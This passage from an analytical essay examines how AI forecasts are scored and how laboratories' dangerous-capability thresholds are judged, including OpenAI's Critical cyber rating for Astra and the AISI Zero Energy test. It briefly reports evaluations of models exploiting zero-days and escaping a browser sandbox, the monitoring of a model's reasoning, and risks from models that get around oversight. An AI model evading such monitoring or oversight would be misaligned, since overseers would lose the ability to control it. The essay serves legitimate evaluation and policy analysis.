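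They are much stricter about time than Kokotajlo and Lifland. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would explicitly become part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked the prediction a miss in 2019, although chips were central to US export controls by 2022. They explain that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Under that rule, a company valuation that arrives in October instead of June fails or earns at most half a point, whereas the multiplier gives 44%. The strict rule is a better test of a forecaster, but readers can learn more from the multiplier about what to expect next.

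### Tetlock on excuses

Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts over about two decades and described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) how they defended the ones that failed. Some argued that the conditions for the forecast had never been met, that something outside their field had intervened, that the event had almost happened, or that only their timing was off. Others said that theirs had been the right mistake to make, or that unlikely things sometimes happen. Experts who had been right seldom wondered whether they had been lucky, and those who had been wrong changed their minds less than they had earlier said they would.

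Tetlock thought such defenses could be true. Some forecasts do fail narrowly. To tell an excuse from an explanation, it helps to know whether the forecaster offered the defense before the miss, and whether the miss changed what they believed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe *AI 2027* as roughly on track but slower, which is the same "off on timing" defense that Tetlock's experts gave. The pace multiplier more or less measures how far off the timing was. Tetlock's experts mostly used the defense to avoid changing their views, but Kokotajlo and Lifland stated how much slower progress was and changed their forecasts. They moved their expected dates later during 2025, when progress was slower than they expected, and earlier in 2026, when it was faster.

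A second apparent excuse also holds up fairly well. In November 2025 the AI 2027 team added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which Alexander wrote for the launch, had already made the same distinction and suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Many readers would still have missed the caveat, because the scenario's opening called the story the team's "best guess".

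Their doubts about the public salience survey are closer to what Tetlock had in mind. They questioned the measure only after it went against them, and there is no sign that they looked as hard at revenue, which favored them. But they still reported the survey result as their biggest error. For research uplift, they kept the less flattering calculation and objected to it afterwards, and people protecting a reputation rarely do this. They also discounted at least one success as too easy.

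Cotra does best on this test, since she resolved her most doubtful case against herself and warned that her choice of tasks made AI look better. The State of AI Report gives half points for "it almost happened", but it does so under a public rule that applies to every prediction. Its stated preference for predictions that are "wrong in an informative way" is closer to an excuse, because almost any miss can be called informative.

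A condition that the AI Futures Project clarified in August 2026 poses a greater risk. Its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, although its supporting documents had earlier implied that the dates allowed for other slowdowns. The team made the change before any deadline had passed, and a forecast of what is technically possible is useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down. But the condition also gives the forecasters the first defense on Tetlock's list. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030. If a government restricts training in 2028 and the milestone has not arrived by April 2030, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, and the AI Futures Project has not named anyone to decide how much of the delay the restriction caused.

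## Dangerous capability levels set by the laboratories

AI companies' safety policies define dangerous capability levels, and the companies judge whether their own models have reached them. Unlike forecasters' grades of their own predictions, these ratings affect the AI systems being judged, because the policies require extra safeguards once a model reaches a level. Forecasters have used the ratings to settle questions about risk, so a company can end up resolving a question about its own product.

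### Who decides, and on what evidence

OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that, before advising on a release, the advisory group reviews written reports and judges how much risk remains.

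Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies with different vocabularies:

| Company | Levels | Example of a threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | AI Safety Levels | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
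| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Gives people with limited resources significant help toward a mass-casualty attack | Internal safety councils |

The laboratories' levels are not interchangeable. To resolve a question on whether "any laboratory" will reach OpenAI's Critical level, somebody would have to translate the other companies' ratings into OpenAI's levels, because a company that never uses the term "Critical" could not settle the question with its own ratings.

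All three thresholds depend on words of degree. OpenAI's 2023 framework, which Epoch AI quotes, rated a model High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that let anyone with basic training create such a threat. A resolver has to decide what baseline to use, how much improvement over it is meaningful, and how much training is basic.

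Experiments can narrow the disagreement. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices simulate part of an attack, some with an AI model and some without. In a similar study, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) for those with AI as for those with only the internet.

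The practical effect of a 4.7-to-1 odds ratio depends on how many novices would have succeeded without AI. A baseline of 5% implies about 20% with AI, and a baseline of 40% implies about 76%. OpenAI's threshold does not include a number to compare the result with. A reasonable person could call either increase meaningful, or could object that a written protocol is still far from a weapon.

### The four risk questions for 2025

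AI Digest's survey asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025 in the four areas it then tracked:

| Risk area | Increase | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
| CBRN | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.490 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Annulled | None |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.123 |

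A forecaster who gave the median answer every time would have an average Brier score of

(0.160 + 0.490 + 0.123) / 3 ≈ 0.258

Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.250, which is slightly better.

The persuasion question had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. If OpenAI had kept the category, the median forecaster's average score over four questions would have been 0.283 if the company raised the rating and 0.233 if it left the rating alone. Someone who always says 50% would have averaged 0.250 in both cases, so the persuasion question would have decided whether the median forecaster did better than that.

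The April revision also abolished the low and medium levels, on which the cybersecurity and autonomy questions depended. Both questions could still be scored because OpenAI had already rated its o3-mini model medium for autonomy in January and its deep research system medium for cybersecurity in February. If OpenAI had revised the policy at New Year instead, only the CBRN question would have had usable terms, and the median forecaster's only score on OpenAI's risk ratings would have been 0.49.

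That poor score came partly from how people read the threshold. A model could qualify by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping a novice create any CBRN threat. Epoch AI found that many respondents argued, correctly in its view, that truly new threats would be hard for a model to develop. But they also doubted that a model could meaningfully help novices, which was the easier way to qualify and the way the question resolved. Some respondents may also have expected OpenAI to understate the risk. Epoch AI considers this a small part of the explanation, because the same suspicion should have lowered forecasts in every area.

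### Biologists and a virology test

In a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar underestimate among specialists. It asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It also asked how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities, and when AI would gain them.

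One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match such a team. Most of the experts did not expect that before 2030. The institute and SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit behind the test, later found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, a few months after the experts made their forecasts.

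The ability was easy to score because the study tied it to a named test and a human comparison group. If the study had asked when AI would give "meaningful help with biology", the experts could have argued that their forecast of 2030 might still prove right. But the test covers only one skill. A model can diagnose a failed experiment for someone who lacks the dexterity, equipment or patience to run the next one, so the result does not prove that the experts were five years wrong about the danger. Still, AISI's tests suggest that models do have this skill. By late 2025 the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory work.

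Nobody will be able to score the experts' risk estimates for a very long time. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher one, so each quiet year favors the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.997 / 0.985 ≈ 1.012. It would take

ln 2 / ln 1.012 ≈ 57 years

without an epidemic to double the odds in its favor. The date on which AI passes a defined test is one of the few parts of the forecast that anyone can check, which gives whoever chooses the test a lot of influence over whether biologists look well informed.

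### When a company cannot rule it out

OpenAI's High rating for biology began as a precaution with the launch of ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The company applied the High safeguards even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level without having determined that the model needed it. Google DeepMind's policy is to set alert thresholds below its capability levels, so that a model triggers a review before it is likely to be dangerous.

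This is good safety practice but awkward for forecasters. AI Digest's survey resolved the CBRN question as yes. Suppose its criteria had required a positive finding that a model met the threshold, and the resolver had decided that OpenAI made none in 2025. The median forecaster's 30% would then have scored 0.09 instead of 0.49, and the average over the three questions would have fallen from 0.258 to 0.124. However, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 did seem to meet the threshold by the end of the year, so a resolver who did not rely on OpenAI's wording might still have said yes.

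A precautionary rating depends on the quality of the tests as well as the ability of the model. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a company's next model will have some dangerous ability. If it does, she thinks there is a 95% chance that the company will be unable to rule it out. If it doesn't, she still thinks there is a 50% chance, because the tests are not very good. Her forecast for a precautionary rating should be

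(0.30 × 0.95) + (0.70 × 0.50) = 0.635

which is more than double her forecast for the ability itself. If models start getting full marks on the tests the company uses to reassure itself, the 50% might rise to 80%, and her forecast would rise to about 85% with no change in her view of the model.

Laboratories justify releases partly by citing upper limits on what a model could do, but the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that almost no remaining tests can establish those limits. A run of precautionary ratings could therefore mean that models are becoming more dangerous, that tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, or both.

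OpenAI made both kinds of declaration about Astra in under a month. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the unreleased model. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold.

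A question that asked whether OpenAI would "rate a model Critical" by August 31 would have had no clear answer. A forecaster who gave it 20% would score 0.64 if the August 7 announcement counted and 0.04 if it didn't. Question writers can avoid this by asking two questions, one about when a company first applies a level's safeguards and one about when it states that a model has reached the level. The first is more useful to customers and regulators, who care about what the company will do, while the second is closer to a forecast of AI capabilities.

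The second question also needs a long deadline or an outside judge, because the company may never confirm a precautionary rating. Once it has put the safeguards in place, it has little reason to finish the tests that would show whether they were needed. The criteria should also cover the case where further testing shows that the model lacks the ability. A precautionary "yes" would still accurately record what the company did, but a forecaster who doubted the ability would have been right.

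### Astra and the outside testers

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. The words "many", "hardened" and "critical" all need interpretation.

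OpenAI's own evidence was strong but came from a small number of targets. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. On that version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

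Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra with OpenAI, reached a more mixed conclusion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular wrote that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular's own browser attack worked only because the test had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that normally contains a compromised page.

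On a literal reading, Irregular's finding counts against a rating that requires success against hardened targets. OpenAI can answer that "fully hardened" is a higher standard than "hardened", and that its own experts saw Astra get through a browser with the sandbox working. The finding and the answer can both be true. A forecaster who had studied the threshold carefully and bet against a Critical rating could still have felt that the result was unfair, because one of OpenAI's testing partners had used nearly the same word to describe what Astra could not do.

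AISI's tests came three months later. Its staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

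| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the condition about attacking hardened targets from start to finish better than the one about many real-world systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is enough to be fairly confident that it beats this network at least 78% of the time, because a model with a lower success rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. But the attempts were all on one network with no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

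As a resolver, AISI has an advantage over OpenAI because it does not sell the model. But it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model with its cyber safeguards disabled, as it did with Astra, so a company could delay a verdict by being slow to provide access. AISI also had not yet tested other companies' leading models on Zero Energy, so a question about the first model to solve it would have resolved in OpenAI's favor even if one of Anthropic's models could have solved it sooner.

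The timing would also have mattered for a question on whether a model would reach Critical by the end of September. Such a question resolves yes if OpenAI's word is enough, but no if AISI must also agree. The institute's test may not help resolve many more questions. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected models to take much longer to beat the range. If a model beats a network every time, that can show the model is dangerous, but the network can no longer help show that a stronger model isn't.

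Evaluators who work inside a company see more than outside evaluators but can publish less of what they see. After Anthropic's redactions, METR could still share its broadest conclusions about research speed and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is enough for a resolver to decide a forecasting question, but not for anyone who wants to appeal the decision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Having several evaluators resolve a question would be better than relying on one, provided that the criteria specify what happens when they disagree.

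### Counting operations instead

Legislators have mostly avoided words like "meaningful" by setting thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. These rules are mechanical in form, but the European one leaves some room for judgment because a developer can argue that its model is harmless and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

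In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that set performance records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. On that count, most of the year's Claude releases fell below California's threshold, but Anthropic is still covered if any one of its models is above it.

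Outsiders had guessed differently. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure he suggested that the models might have about 450 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers used for each word) and 60 words or word fragments of training text for each parameter, or 27 trillion in all. The usual approximation is six operations per parameter per fragment:

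6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

A resolver would have ruled that the series had crossed California's line based on his earlier estimate, but not based on the later one. A mechanical rule works only on published data, and companies seldom publish their models' training compute. Willison (2025) quotes a correction that Ethan Mollick added to an article after Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and that future models would be much bigger. Almost two years later, most of those models were still under the line.

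The larger problem is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, as he supposes for the sake of argument, a developer using those methods could train an equally capable model with 10²⁶, right at the legal threshold. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the requirement would fall below Europe's lower threshold about two years later. A forecaster who used 10²⁶ as a stand-in for dangerous capability would then be scored on events that the threshold missed. backslashN is more pessimistic about policy, because proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov is less worried, since the most dangerous abilities may still need more computing power.

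An alternative is to set limits by how well a model has learned instead of how much computing it used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing them partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

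A model's loss can be a poor guide to its ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a much lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies also measure loss on different text, so a forecasting question can't meaningfully apply a single threshold to all of them. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new systems AI does. It would also have independent evaluators take part. This approach would probably track danger better, but it would bring back the need for judgment.

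### Reasons to declare late, early or never

Laboratories have an incentive to delay declaring that a model has reached a dangerous capability level. After its August announcement, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. It also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A company that rated the same model High could have avoided much of this. But companies also have reasons not to delay. California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an outside tester might find a capability that the company had denied.

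Companies also have reasons to declare early that a model has reached a dangerous capability level. A precautionary rating protects a company from blame if the model turns out to be dangerous, and it makes the model sound powerful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed and, in the next sentence, as its first to reach Critical. Customers who buy security software may well have seen that rating as a reason to choose Astra.

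The consequences of declaring that a model has reached a dangerous capability level can also change when a company revises its policy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a Critical rating will keep a model off the market. To use this exception, OpenAI would also have to rate a rival's model, and it would have a commercial reason to rate that model as dangerous.

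A company can avoid a declaration by removing the category, as OpenAI did with persuasion, or by keeping a model in-house. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework's risk process covers released models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The Preparedness Framework goes further for Critical models, though outsiders would learn of an internal one only if OpenAI chose to announce it, as it did with Astra. Published evidence can also change. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI (2026) logged changes to its alignment tests almost three weeks after launch, so a question that depends on a system card should specify which version counts.

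The public record does not show that OpenAI declared capability levels late. All three of the ratings that counted in AI Digest's survey went up during 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol offers a better check, because OpenAI had rated it High, not Critical, and AISI later found that it failed every attempt on Zero Energy. That test had a fair chance of exposing a Critical model that OpenAI had deliberately underrated, but it could not have exposed one that OpenAI never gave to AISI.
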